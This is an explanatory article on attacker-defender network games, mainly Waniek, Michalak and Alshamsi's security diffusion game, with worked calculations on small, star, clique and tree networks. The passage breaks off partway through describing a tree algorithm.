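# Attacker-defender games on networks: protecting nodes against a spreading attack

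## The problem, the players and the networks

An attacker-defender game on a network is a mathematical model of a contest over connected targets. A defender divides limited protection among the targets. An attacker then captures one and spreads from it along the connections, trying to take as many targets as possible before the defender notices and stops the attack. Researchers have used games of this kind to study computer viruses, fires, recruitment into criminal groups and competition between firms.

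Suppose a phone company expects a rival to enter its market. The rival will poach customers with discounts and free samples, and each customer who switches will make that customer's friends easier to win over. The company can pay for loyalty offers beforehand, but it cannot afford to keep every customer from switching, so it must choose who gets them. Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi (2019), in *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*, use a case like this to motivate their "security diffusion game". In their other case, a covert organisation recruits through the friends and relatives of its members, and the police or a charity tries to protect the community first.

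Customers influence each other's decisions to leave, although the measured effects are modest. Ferreira, Telang and Godinho de Matos, in *The Effect of Friends' Churn on Consumer Behavior in Mobile Networks*, used a large mobile operator's call records to estimate that each additional friend who left raised a customer's monthly chance of leaving by 0.06 percentage points, against an overall monthly rate of 2.15%. Because friends tend to be alike and may leave for the same reasons without influencing each other, the estimate relies on departures among friends of friends who were not the customer's own friends. Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, in *Target the ego or target the group*, addressed this problem more directly with a randomised experiment. A telecommunications firm put a random selection of likely leavers on a call list, which cut the share who left by 1.9 percentage points from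 17.2%. Listing their friends as well cut it by a further 1.3 points.

Position in the network seems to matter too. *Exploring Peer Effects Associated with User Retention in a Socially Connected Business* reports that when a highly central member of an upscale gym left, other members went less often and cancelled more. Departures of less central members did not have as strong an effect. The study recommends making offers to members of low centrality for short-term results and to members of high centrality for long-term ones.

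In the mathematical version, customers become nodes and friendships become links. Two linked nodes are neighbours. The degree d(v) of a node v is its number of neighbours, and a hub is a node of unusually high degree. The defender has a total budget Φ and gives each node v an amount of protection φ(v), which may be zero. The simplest rule gives each of the n nodes an equal share; other rules give more to poorly connected nodes or important ones. When the attacker captures a node, it becomes activated and normally stays so. The attacker has until a time limit T to capture nodes.

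Hubs pose difficulties for both the attacker and the defender. A captured hub gives the attacker access to many other nodes, which makes it an obvious target. But *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) points out, in a discussion of marketing, that prominent people already have many others competing for their attention, so a campaign does better to wait until it has a good chance of convincing them.

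### Who moves first, and which attack to plan for

These models come from an older family called security games. In the standard version, a defender places a few guards or patrols among a set of targets, and an attacker picks a target. If that target is covered, the defender does better and the attacker does worse. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used ARMOR, a system built on such a game, to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshals Service used a similar system, IRIS, to assign armed marshals to flights.

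Both systems treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits first and the other (the follower) sees that choice before responding. The defender is the leader because protection usually has to be in place before an attack, so the attacker can study it first. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe this surveillance as the approach's foundational assumption but doubt that it always happens, because watching costs money, undercover officers are hard to spot, and some attackers will not bother.

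Surveillance helps the attacker less if the defender can randomise. Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol. An attacker who sees where the patrol is goes to the other terminal and always succeeds. If the police choose the terminal by tossing a coin each morning, an attacker who knows this but not the result of the toss fails half the time.

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in finite zero-sum games where both sides can randomise, committing first leads to the same result as choosing simultaneously. The security diffusion game is also zero-sum, since the attacker scores the number of nodes activated within the time limit and the defender scores minus that number. But the defender does not randomise. It chooses a fixed amount of protection for each node, and the attacker sees every amount before starting.

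A best reply is a choice that no other choice beats, given what the other player has done. The attacker's best reply to a given allocation of protection is the optimal attack, and it is the fair test of a defence. For example, putting all the protection on three hubs looks excellent against an attacker who heads for hubs however much effort that takes, but it may be dreadful against one who goes round them. A score from a poor attack therefore reflects the attacker's mistakes as well as the quality of the defence, whereas a score from the optimal attack shows the most nodes that any attacker can capture.

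The guarantee is pessimistic because real attackers may lack information or respond badly. A defender could exploit that, but only by knowing in advance what mistakes the attacker will make. A more serious problem is that researchers often cannot calculate the optimal attack on large networks. They instead use the best of several simple attacks, which gives only a lower bound on the damage an optimal attack would do.

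### How an attack spreads

In a random spread, the attacker chooses at most where to start, and chance determines where the attack goes next. Computer viruses and fires are the usual examples. In a steered spread, the attacker chooses each node in turn, as a recruiter or a sales team might.

Steered spreading was first modelled without a defender. In *Optimal diversification strategies in the networks of related products* (2017), Alshamsi and colleagues set out a model in which the nodes are economic activities and a region chooses which to develop next. The larger the share of related activities a region already has, the more likely it is to succeed in a new one. Targeting the hubs too early was a poor strategy. In one setting of the model, the best time to target them was when 10% to 15% of the peripheral nodes were active.

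*Computational Aspects of Optimal Strategic Network Diffusion* (Waniek, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2018) later studied how hard it is to find the best order in such a model. It contrasts this problem with the much larger literature on choosing good starting nodes, where the spread itself is still random.

A spread steered by an attacker is not always more dangerous than a random one. In the security diffusion game, the attacker chooses the order in which to attack nodes but cannot start on one until the last has fallen, whereas a virus can try to infect all the neighbours of all its victims at once.

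The other distinction is how many contacts it takes for a node to fall. In simple contagion, one can be enough. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) gives gossip, job advice and infectious disease as examples. In complex contagion, a node needs reinforcement from several activated neighbours, which is more plausible for behaviour that is risky or requires sacrifice, such as joining a protest. In the paper's simulations, a new social norm spread like a simple contagion when following it required little sacrifice and people were not very conformist, and like a complex one when it required a lot and conformism was strong.

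A precise definition of complex contagion has to separate reinforcement from repetition. Repeated exposures make adoption more likely even if none affects the next, just as two coin tosses are more likely than one to produce a head. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) gives each exposure a probability p₁ of success until a person has met a threshold number of different adopters, and a probability p₂ from then on. The contagion is simple if p₁ equals p₂, and complex with positive reinforcement if p₂ is larger.

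Suppose p₁ is 0.2 and the threshold is two. A person exposed once to each of two adopters then adopts with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 if the contagion is simple, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 if p₂ is 0.8.

Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi class their game as complex contagion because the time needed to capture a node (after the first) is its degree plus its protection, divided by the number of its activated neighbours. This is a borderline case by the definition of Wan and colleagues, and I think it is closer to simple contagion than the label suggests. A second activated neighbour halves the capture time, just as a second independent exposure at a constant rate would halve the average wait. Under either label, an attacker who can choose the order of capture may gain by surrounding a well-protected node before trying to capture it.

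### Measuring a node's importance

If some nodes deserve more protection than others, the defender needs a way to rank them. A centrality measure is a formula that scores each node's importance from its position in the network. Three are standard:

- Degree centrality ranks nodes by their number of neighbours.
- Closeness centrality is high for nodes that are, on average, few steps away from all the others.
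- Betweenness centrality is high for nodes that lie on many of the shortest paths between other nodes.

Centrality measures can disagree even in a small network. *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues, 2014) shows a network of 13 nodes in which two nodes tie for the highest degree, only one of them has the highest betweenness, and a third node has the highest closeness.

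All three measures score a node by its individual role, so they can miss what nodes do together. In the same 13-node network, three nodes jointly connect the left side to the right. Vaccinating all three would stop a disease from crossing, but vaccinating only one would not.

The Shapley value is one way to credit individuals for such joint effects. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the people who produced them. Using it on a network requires a value for every possible group of nodes. If a group is built up by adding nodes one at a time, a node's score is the amount it adds to the group's value when it joins, averaged over every order in which the nodes could be added.

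In the degree version, the value of a group is the number of nodes in it plus the number of outside nodes that neighbour it. Node v is credited with adding a node u to this count only if v arrives before every other node in the set made up of u and its neighbours. This set has 1 + d(u) nodes, each equally likely to arrive first, so the probability is 1/(1 + d(u)). The Shapley-value degree centrality of v is exactly the sum of these probabilities over v and its neighbours.

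The Shapley version of degree centrality can give different scores to two nodes of degree 3, which ordinary degree centrality scores equally in a network of a given size. The centre of a four-node star scores 1/4 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.75, while a node in a group of four that are all linked only to each other scores 4 × 1/4 = 1. The star's centre scores higher because its neighbours have no other links.

The other two measures also have Shapley versions, which differ only in the value of a group. For closeness, Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi count the nodes in the group and every node within three steps of it. For betweenness, the value depends on what share of the shortest paths between nodes outside the group pass through it.

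### The shapes of network

Some networks are simple enough for exact calculation. In a star, one central node is linked to every other node, and there are no other links. In a clique, every node is linked to every other. In a tree, there is exactly one path between any two nodes, so an attacker has no alternative routes.

For larger experiments researchers generate networks by recipes that involve chance. Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi used random trees and four other types:

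- A random graph gives every pair of nodes the same probability of a link. Most nodes end up fairly near the average degree, here 10.
- A preferential-attachment network grows one node at a time. Each newcomer links to three existing nodes and favours those that already have many links, so that some early nodes become large hubs.
- A scale-free network has many nodes of low degree and a few of high degree, in proportions that follow a power law. Preferential attachment is one way to get this pattern. The authors also produced it directly, by fixing the degrees first, between 2 and 10, and then joining the nodes at random.
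- A small-world network starts as a ring in which each node has links to its nearest neighbours. The recipe then moves each link, with some probability, to a random place. A few such shortcuts make the whole network only a few steps across, while a node's neighbours still tend to be neighbours of each other.

The small-world networks had a rewiring probability of 0.25, which is fairly high. Lorenzetti and colleagues associate the typical small-world features with probabilities up to about 0.1, so these networks already somewhat resemble random graphs.

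Shortcuts carry a contagion to new parts of a network, while tight local clusters supply the repeated contacts on which complex contagion depends. Clustering can therefore help complex contagions, but Wan and colleagues found that it does so less often than researchers had long believed. Even under the most favourable conditions, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂ they examined. Their contagions spread by chance, however, whereas an attacker who directs the spread can seek out the clusters.

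The generated network types also differ in how many links they have. The average degree is 10 in the random graphs and small-world networks, about 6 under preferential attachment and just under 2 in the trees. For the scale-free networks it works out to roughly 2.8, if the parameter of 3 is the power-law exponent. When an attack spreads further on one type than on another, some of the difference may come from the number of links rather than their arrangement.

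## A game in which the attacker chooses every step

In the security diffusion game, the defender gives each node a nonnegative amount of protection, with the total limited to the budget Φ. The attacker sees the whole allocation, then chooses an order in which to capture nodes one at a time. The attacker can start anywhere, but every later node must have at least one neighbour that has already been captured. The score is the number of nodes captured by the time limit T.

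The game involves no chance. Each capture takes a known amount of time, so anyone who knows the allocation and the order of attack can calculate the score by addition.

### How long a capture takes

Write a(v) for the number of v's neighbours that the attacker holds when it turns to v. The activation time τ(v) is then:

- τ(v) = d(v) + φ(v) if v is the first node in the attack
- τ(v) = (d(v) + φ(v)) / a(v) for every later node

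For example, a customer might have four friends and a loyalty offer worth two units of protection. A rival needs 6 units of time to win the customer if it has won over one of the friends, 3 if it has won over two, and 1.5 if it has won over all four.

The formula includes protection because it is meant to slow the attacker down, and a(v) because people give in more easily when more of their friends have. Waniek and colleagues include the degree because three captured friends should count for less with someone who has thirty friends than with someone who has four. Not every model of contagion takes degree into account. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* (2016) explains that in some threshold models a person adopts an opinion once a critical fraction of friends have done so, and in others once a critical number have.

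The security diffusion game mixes the two. The formula for later nodes splits into d(v)/a(v) plus φ(v)/a(v). The first part depends only on the fraction of neighbours captured, but the second depends on the number. Ten units of protection on a node with a single neighbour always add ten units to the time the attacker needs to capture it, but on a hub they add only one if the attacker has already captured ten of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore weaken a hub's protection, though capturing the neighbours also takes time.

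Waniek and colleagues describe the formula as a form of the Tullock contest function, which economists use for contests where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The resemblance is easier to see with the formula inverted, as a(v) / (d(v) + φ(v)). The captured neighbours are the attacker's effort, and the uncaptured neighbours plus the protection are the defender's. One unit of protection therefore has the same effect as one extra neighbour that can never be captured.

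The first node has no captured neighbours, so the model treats it as if it had one, and the attacker needs the full d(v) + φ(v) to capture it. This makes a hub a hard place to start.

The paper illustrates the arithmetic on a network of nine nodes, five of which the attacker captures:

| Node | Degree | Protection | Captured neighbours | Time needed | Time on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
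| v8 | 3 | 1 | none (first node) | 4 | 4 |
| v6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| v3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| v4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 24 |
| v7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 26 |

The last capture is quick because the attacker already holds both of v7's neighbours. But this order is not the best for every time limit. Node v3 has only one neighbour, v6, so capturing v3 makes no other node easier to capture. If the attacker leaves v3 until last, the clock reads 4, 12, 19, 21 and 26 after the successive captures. With a time limit of 21, the attacker then captures four nodes instead of three.

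The captured nodes only have to form one connected piece, so Waniek and colleagues overstate the requirement when they say that the attacker's sequence forms a path. In the example, v3 is a dead end, and the attacker has to reach v4 from a node it captured earlier. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the deadline. In the example, a capture completed exactly at T counts, but the paper's algorithms require the attacker to finish before T. The calculations below follow the example.

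### Where the formula comes from

The formula is adapted from Alshamsi, Pinheiro and Hidalgo's model of economic development. In *Optimal diversification strategies in the networks of related products*, two products are neighbours if countries tend to export both. A country that tries to enter activity i succeeds with probability

p = B × (active neighbours of i / all neighbours of i)^α

where B is the chance of success when every related activity is already present, and α sets how much related activities matter. If α is 0 they do not matter at all, and if α is 1 the chance of success is proportional to the share that are present. A country that keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average. With B and α both equal to 1, as Waniek and colleagues assume in their companion paper on strategic diffusion, the expected time is the degree divided by the number of active neighbours. Adding φ(v) to the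 degree gives the formula of the security game.

Some data support setting α to 1. Alshamsi and her co-authors estimated α at 1.03 for countries entering new export products over four years, and at 1.09 for countries entering new research fields over three. Their estimates of B were well below 1 (0.16 and 0.74), but B only changes all the times by the same factor. These estimates don't show that α is close to 1 for phone customers or recruits to a criminal group.

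The original model had no opponent. It left out competition on the grounds that new exporters of a product take, on average, less than 1% of its world market and so hardly compete with each other. The country also had a different aim, which was to activate the whole network as quickly as possible, with no deadline.

The security game also replaces the random time needed to capture a node with its average. This would change nothing for a country minimising its expected total time, because the expected total is the sum of the averages. It matters when there is a deadline. An attacker with one unit of time left cannot capture a node that needs four, whereas in the original model it would have one attempt with a one-in-four chance of success.

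### Fifteen ways to divide the protection

Ideally, a defender would work out the best attack on every possible allocation and choose the allocation that loses the fewest nodes. This takes far too much calculation on most networks, so Waniek and colleagues compare fifteen simple rules. Three make little or no use of the network's shape, and the other twelve are "High" and "Low" versions of rules based on a centrality measure c.

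| Rule | Protection given to node v |
|---|---|
| Equality | s* − d(v), or zero if that is negative |
| Uniform | Φ / n |
| Random | Φ × r(v) / (sum of r over all nodes), with each r drawn at random between 0 and 1 |
| High c | Φ × c(v) / (sum of c over all nodes) |
| Low c | Φ × (1/c(v)) / (sum of 1/c over all nodes) |

The Equality rule distributes the budget like water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor. The nodes' degrees are the heights of the floor and s* is the water level, so nodes of low degree get the most and a hub whose degree is above s* gets nothing. The idea comes from an earlier game with random spread, in which the defender did best by making all targets equally secure. No other allocation delays the first capture for longer. But the rule equalises only the time needed to capture a node first, or with one captured neighbour. Once the attack is under way, the well-connected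 nodes take less time to capture than the rest.

The Uniform rule is similar to Equality but simpler. It leaves differences in degree as they are, so hubs remain harder to capture than other nodes. The Random rule is a benchmark that any sensible rule should beat.

For the centrality rules, the authors draw their reasons from many different fields:

- **High Degree:** earlier research on epidemics and other kinds of diffusion found that hubs are of key importance.
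- **Low Degree:** some criminal groups tend to recruit lonely and isolated people.
- **High Betweenness:** a bank that lies between many others can bring down a financial system if it runs short of cash.
- **Low Betweenness and High Closeness:** organisations have "pulse-takers", who are close to everyone without being on many of the shortest paths, and who may attract attacks because they matter to the organisation and are easy to reach.
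- **Low Closeness:** isolated people depend on a few neighbours for information, which can make them easier to target.
- **High and Low Shapley versions of degree, closeness and betweenness:** the Shapley value takes account of what nodes do jointly, so it may identify whole areas that need protection.

These are reasons to try the rules, but they don't show that the rules will work in this game. Several conflict with each other, and some do not fit the model well. For instance, a recruiter may prefer isolated people because they are easier to persuade, but the formula already makes low-degree nodes quick to capture, and the Equality rule compensates for that.

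The High Degree rule gives each node protection in proportion to its degree. Although the paper does not mention it, this multiplies every activation time by the same number, 1 + Φ/D, where D is the sum of all the degrees. The attacker's best order is therefore the same as on an unprotected network, and the defence works only by slowing the whole attack. If Φ equals D, the attacker can do no more in 20 units of time than it could in 10 without protection.

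### A four-node network worked through

Suppose a network is a triangle of nodes A, B and C, with a fourth node, D, linked only to A. The degrees are 3 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, which add up to 8. Let the defender's budget also be 8.

Under Equality the water level is 4, so A gets 1 unit, B and C get 2 each, and D gets 3. Uniform gives every node 2 units. High Degree gives each node one unit of protection per neighbour. The table shows the least time an attacker needs to capture one, two, three and four nodes under these rules and two others, and with no protection.

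| Rule | Protection of A, B, C, D | 1 node | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Equality | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Uniform | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 8 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| High Degree | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Low Degree | 1.14, 1.71, 1.71, 3.43 | 3.71 | 7.43 | 9.5 | 13.93 |
| High Betweenness | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

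In the Uniform row, degree plus protection is 5 for A, 4 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D. The quickest single capture is D, at 3. Capturing two nodes takes at least 8, which the attacker can achieve by taking D then A (3 + 5) or B then C (4 + 4). For three nodes, the attacker should take B and C first and then A, which takes only 2.5 because two of its neighbours are already captured, for a total of 10.5. Taking A, then B, then C would take 11 (5 + 4 + 2), and D, then A, then B would take 12. Adding D at the end brings the total for all four nodes to 13.5.

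Under Equality every node starts at 4. The attacker captures the triangle's three nodes in 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 and D at 14. Under High Degree the starting values are 6, 4, 4 and 2. The attacker can capture D in 2, but it gets three nodes sooner by taking B, C and A in 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, and then D at 13. Each of these times is twice the corresponding time without protection, as expected when Φ equals the sum of the degrees.

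The best of the three rules depends on the time limit. If T is 3.5, Equality loses no nodes and the other two lose one each. If T is 10.75, High Degree loses two nodes and the others lose three each. If T is 13.75, Equality loses three nodes and the others lose the whole network. If T is 6, 9 or 12, all three do equally well. Uniform is never the only best or the only worst of the three.

High Degree does well in the middle because A takes the longest to capture of the triangle's nodes, and the rule makes it take even longer. The tradeoff is that the rule leaves D quick to capture, which helps an attacker who has time for only one node or who needs only D to complete the set.

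For two nodes, no rule can do better than the three in the table. Degree plus protection adds up to 16 over the whole network, and the network splits into two linked pairs, A with D and B with C, so the attacker can always capture one of the pairs by time 8. For three nodes, a defender can beat all three rules by giving 3.5 units to A, 2.25 each to B and C, and nothing to D, which delays the third capture until 11.75. For four nodes, the best allocation gives nothing to A, 1 unit each to B and C, and 6 to D, which delays the capture of the whole network until 14.5. A defender should therefore give D nothing if they expect to discover the attack at 11.5, but most of the budget if they expect to discover it at 14.25.

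The other two rules in the table are worse than Equality for some time limits and never better. Low Degree protects D too much, taking protection from the triangle to make D harder to capture than any other node. High Betweenness puts the entire budget on A, the only node that lies on a shortest path between two others. The attacker captures B and C in the time they take without protection, then captures A in half the time it would otherwise take.

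Some of the remaining rules fail on this network. Low Betweenness divides by the betweenness of B, C and D, which is zero. In the Shapley version of betweenness, the scores add up to zero, because Shapley values always sum to the value of the group containing every node, and that group leaves no outside nodes for paths to connect. The scores here are 2/3 for A, −1/6 each for B and C, and −1/3 for D, so the High formula divides by zero and the Low formula gives A a negative amount of protection. These formulas must have been adjusted for the experiments, but the paper does not explain how.

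Shapley closeness avoids this problem, but it gives all four nodes the same score. It counts the nodes within three steps of a group, and every node in this network is within three steps of every other. The High and Low versions therefore both become the Uniform rule. The same happens on any network in which no two nodes are more than three steps apart.

### What the model assumes

The attacker sees the exact amount of protection on every node. In the airport games it knew only the odds of meeting a patrol, and the difference can be large. In the four-node network with T = 4.5, degree plus protection averages 4, so at least one node always has a total of 4 or less, and an attacker who can see the allocation always captures something. Suppose instead that the defender secretly picks B, C or D at random, leaves it unprotected, and uses the budget, which is just large enough, to raise the totals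 of the other three nodes above 4.5. An attacker who cannot see which node is unprotected finds it one time in three, so the expected loss falls from one node to a third of a node.

In many standard games, a defender does not need to worry about whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, under a natural restriction on how guards can be assigned, the best strategy to commit to publicly is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. But they found that this often fails when the attacker can hit several targets, so there is little reason to expect it to hold in a game where the attacker's main aim is to do so.

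The defender does nothing between the first move and time T. Botteghi, Centonze and colleagues (2026), in *Network Security under Heterogeneous Cyber-Risk Profiles and Contagion*, suggest letting the attacker move first in models where the defender responds to an attack already under way, for example by isolating computers infected with ransomware. Many real defenders both prepare and respond. In the security diffusion game, the attack continues undisturbed until T and then ends completely, so the game cannot represent a partial response.

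Every node is worth the same. The paper on the original diffusion model also makes this assumption, calls it "a convenient baseline", and notes that each activity could instead have its own value. Hidalgo has since worked on a version of that problem. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (Stojkoski and Hidalgo, 2025) looks for the set of new activities that takes the least effort to bring an economy to a target level of complexity, which the paper uses as an indicator of growth potential.

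For security the assumption is harder to defend. Botteghi and colleagues object that many models of contagion treat the attacker as wanting only to infect as many machines as possible, when it may be after a few particular ones. In their own model, the attacker and the defender can value each node differently. Giving nodes different values would be a small change to the security diffusion game if both sides agreed on them, since one could add up values instead of counting nodes. But if the two sides disagreed, the game would no longer be zero-sum, and the best attack for the attacker might not be the worst for the defender.

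A single defender controls the whole budget, which suits a phone company or a police force but not a network of computers with separate owners. An owner who buys protection may push the attacker towards someone else, which encourages everyone to buy too much. But protection can also stop an attack from spreading to neighbours, who then have less reason to buy their own. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) found that separate defenders generally overprotect when their targets are independent. When an attack on one target could affect others, the defenders could invest too much or too little, depending on the network and how strongly the targets affected each other.

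Finally, the attacker captures one node at a time. In the original model this reflected the cost of developing a new industry, but a company poaching customers can talk to many of them at once. Suppose the attacker in the four-node network still starts from a single node but can then attack all the neighbours of its captured nodes simultaneously. It takes the whole network fastest by capturing A and then attacking B, C and D together. It finishes at time 8 under Equality, 9 under Uniform and 10 under High Degree. This order is reversed when the attacker has to capture nodes one by one, and the network then lasts longest under Equality.

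## Stars, cliques and trees: where best play can be calculated

The best attack is often impractical to calculate on large networks, but stars, cliques and trees are exceptions. Waniek and colleagues work out the best attack on all three and the best defence of stars and cliques, so researchers can compare a simple rule with the exact optimum on these networks.

Defences are easiest to compare by t(k), the least time in which an attacker can capture k nodes, for each k. The attacker can capture k nodes within the time limit T if t(k) is no more than T. A defence that makes t(k) as long as possible for every k is therefore the best whatever the time limit. Such a defence exists on a clique, and almost exists on a star.

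### The star

In a star of n nodes, the centre is connected to all n − 1 outer nodes, and each outer node is connected only to the centre. An attacker who starts with an outer node has to take the centre next, so the centre comes first or second in any attack on two or more nodes.

The attacker therefore never holds more than one neighbour of the node it is trying to capture. If it captures the centre second, it holds only one outer node when it attacks the centre, and each later outer node has only one neighbour, the centre. The division in the activation-time formula therefore never shortens the time, and every node v takes the full d(v) + φ(v) to capture, regardless of its place in the order. This sum is the node's weight. The centre's weight is n − 1 plus its protection, and an outer node's weight is 1 plus its protection.

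An attacker with time for only one node should take the least protected one. An attacker with time for more must take the centre and should add the least protected outer nodes. The same order of attack achieves both. If the centre is the least protected node, the attacker starts there and then takes the outer nodes in rising order of protection. Otherwise, it starts with the least protected outer node, takes the centre, and then takes the remaining outer nodes in rising order of protection.

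The defender should begin by asking whether the budget can stop even the first capture. For that, every node must weigh more than T, so the defender should make the lightest node as heavy as possible. The degrees add up to 2(n − 1), so the weights add up to 2(n − 1) + Φ, and sharing this out evenly makes every node weigh (Φ + 2(n − 1))/n. The centre already weighs n − 1 without protection, so its share of the budget is

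φ(centre) = (Φ − (n − 1)(n − 2)) / n

This is negative unless Φ is at least (n − 1)(n − 2). With a smaller budget, the defender cannot raise the outer nodes to the weight of the centre, and does best to give the centre nothing and each outer node Φ/(n − 1). The Equality rule gives the same allocation in both cases.

The published theorem mistakenly sorts the cases by T without checking the size of the budget. For ten nodes and a budget of 50, its first case gives the centre −2.2 units of protection and puts the first capture at 6.8, but the longest possible delay is 1 + 50/9, or about 6.56. The theorem includes a case in which the outer nodes share the whole budget, but its printed conditions can hold only when the budget is large enough that this case isn't needed. The proof handles small budgets correctly.

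If the time limit is too long for the defender to stop the first capture, the best defence is to put everything on the centre. For k of 2 or more,

t(k) = (n − 1) + φ(centre) + (k − 1) + (protection on the k − 1 least protected outer nodes)

The two protection terms sum to at most Φ, and they reach Φ when the defender puts the whole budget on the centre. This allocation therefore maximises t(k) for every k ≥ 2. It also lets the attacker take an outer node in one unit of time, but the defender would lose one node anyway.

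Suppose the star has ten nodes and the budget is 100, which is enough to equalise all the weights because that requires at least 72. The table also includes the High Degree rule, which gives half the budget to the centre because the centre has half of all the link ends.

| Defence | Protection of centre, each outer node | t(1) | t(2) | t(3) | t(5) | t(9) | t(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
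| Equality | 2.8, 10.8 | 11.8 | 23.6 | 35.4 | 59 | 106.2 | 118 |
| Uniform | 10, 10 | 11 | 30 | 41 | 63 | 107 | 118 |
| High Degree | 50, 5.56 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 85.2 | 111.4 | 118 |
| Everything on the centre | 100, 0 | 1 | 110 | 111 | 113 | 117 | 118 |

Equality is the only allocation that stops every attack with a time limit below 11.8. But at T = 60, Equality loses five nodes and Uniform loses four, while putting everything on the centre loses only one. High Degree also loses only one, because 50 units on the centre are enough to delay the second capture past 60.

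A defender who doesn't know the time limit T should still put everything on the centre. This loses at most one more node than the best defence for that T, and the extra loss occurs when T is between 1 and 11.8. Equality can do much worse. If T is 108, it loses nine nodes when the defender could have lost only one.

The High Betweenness rule produces this defence automatically, since the centre of a star is the only node on a shortest path between two others. The same rule did badly on the four-node network of the previous section, where the attacker could weaken the protected node by capturing two of its neighbours first. On a star there is no way round the centre and no way to surround it without capturing it. (Stars return in a later section, on models where the defender also designs the network.)

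### The clique

In a clique every node has n − 1 neighbours, so the nodes differ only in their protection. When the attacker turns to its i-th node, it already holds i − 1 nodes, and all of them are neighbours of the new one. The capture therefore takes

(n − 1 + φ) / (i − 1)

for every node after the first, and n − 1 + φ for the first. The divisors run 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n − 1.

The best attack takes the nodes in rising order of protection. To see why, suppose an attacker takes node x before node y although x has more protection. Let p be the divisor at x's turn and q the divisor at y's turn, so that q is at least p. If the attacker swaps the two, the total time falls by

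(φ(x) − φ(y)) × (1/p − 1/q)

which is zero if x and y are the first two nodes and positive otherwise. The swap changes nothing else, because only the number of nodes already captured matters for the other captures. An attacker also gains by replacing a node in its plan with a less protected one that it had left out. An order that no such change can improve is a rising one, and it is the best order for every time limit.

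The defender's best reply to this is the Uniform rule. Waniek and colleagues prove it by taking two neighbouring nodes in the order of attack with unequal protection, and showing that the attack slows down if the defender gives both their average. (A denominator in the printed proof should be 2i(i − 1) instead of 2i(i + 1), but both are positive, so the conclusion stands.)

A shorter proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality, a standard result about two equally long lists of numbers. If one list rises while the other falls, the average of the products of their matching entries is at most the product of the two averages. Let the rising list be the amounts of protection in the order of attack. Let the falling list be 1, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as far as 1/(k − 1), followed by zeros for the nodes that the attacker leaves alone. Then the total delay that protection causes in the first k captures is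 at most

(Φ/n) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1))

The Uniform rule reaches this limit exactly. The argument works for any k, so Uniform simultaneously makes every t(k) as long as possible, which even the best allocation on a star could not do.

The result also has an intuitive explanation. If the attacker took the nodes in random order, each position in the order would hold Φ/n units of protection on average, so the expected time for k captures would not depend on how the defender had divided the budget. An attacker who can see the protection does at least as well by choosing a good order. Under the Uniform rule all orders are equally good, so seeing the protection doesn't help.

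For a clique of ten nodes with a budget of 100, Uniform gives every node a combined degree and protection of 19. The first two captures take 19 time units each, the third takes 9.5, and the tenth takes 2.1. The attacker captures the whole clique by time 72.8, spending more than half of that time on the first two nodes. At T = 60, the defender loses five nodes.

Putting the whole budget on one node here would lose the defender all ten nodes by T = 60. The attacker would take the nine unprotected nodes by time 33.5. Since these are all neighbours of the protected node, it would fall after a further 109/9, or about 12.1. On a star of the same size, with the same budget and time limit, this was the best defence and lost one node.

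The clique is of limited use for choosing between rules. All its nodes have the same degree, so Equality gives the same allocation as Uniform. The High and Low rules based on degree and closeness, including their Shapley versions, also give this allocation, because every node has the same score on these measures. The betweenness rules are undefined, since no shortest path in a clique passes through a third node. Of the fifteen rules, only Random gives a different allocation. The clique therefore shows that an uneven defence can be a mistake, but not which measure of importance a defender should use on other networks.

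### Attacking a tree

In any tree, including a star, each node after the first has exactly one captured neighbour when the attacker targets it. The captured nodes always form one connected piece, so if the target had two captured neighbours, there would be two paths between them, one inside the piece and one through the target. This is impossible because a tree has only one path between any two nodes.

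Each node therefore takes its full weight, d(v) + φ(v), to capture, and the order of capture doesn't affect the total time. The attacker only has to choose the largest connected set of nodes whose total weight is within the time limit.

If the attacker takes the whole tree, the total is the sum of all degrees plus the sum of all protection. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 links, and each link adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the time needed is

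t(n) = 2(n − 1) + Φ

for any allocation that spends the whole budget. This is why every row in the star's table ends in 118. The defender's choices affect only how quickly the attacker can capture part of the tree. On the four-node network of the previous section, which is not a tree, they also affected the time needed to capture all the nodes.

In their companion paper on strategic diffusion, Waniek and colleagues show more generally that an attacker who wants the whole network, from a given start, can split the network at every node whose removal would disconnect it and plan the capture of each piece separately. In a tree, each piece is a single link, so the pieces need no further planning.

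Partial captures do need planning, because the attacker may have to take a heavy node to reach several light ones. Checking every connected set would take too long. A star of 41 nodes has more than a trillion of them, since the centre can go with any selection of the 40 outer nodes. Waniek and colleagues avoid this by building up the answer from small parts of the tree:

1. Choose one node as the root. Every other node then has a parent, which is its neighbour on the way to the root, and may have children on the other side. A node's branch consists of the node and everything beyond it.
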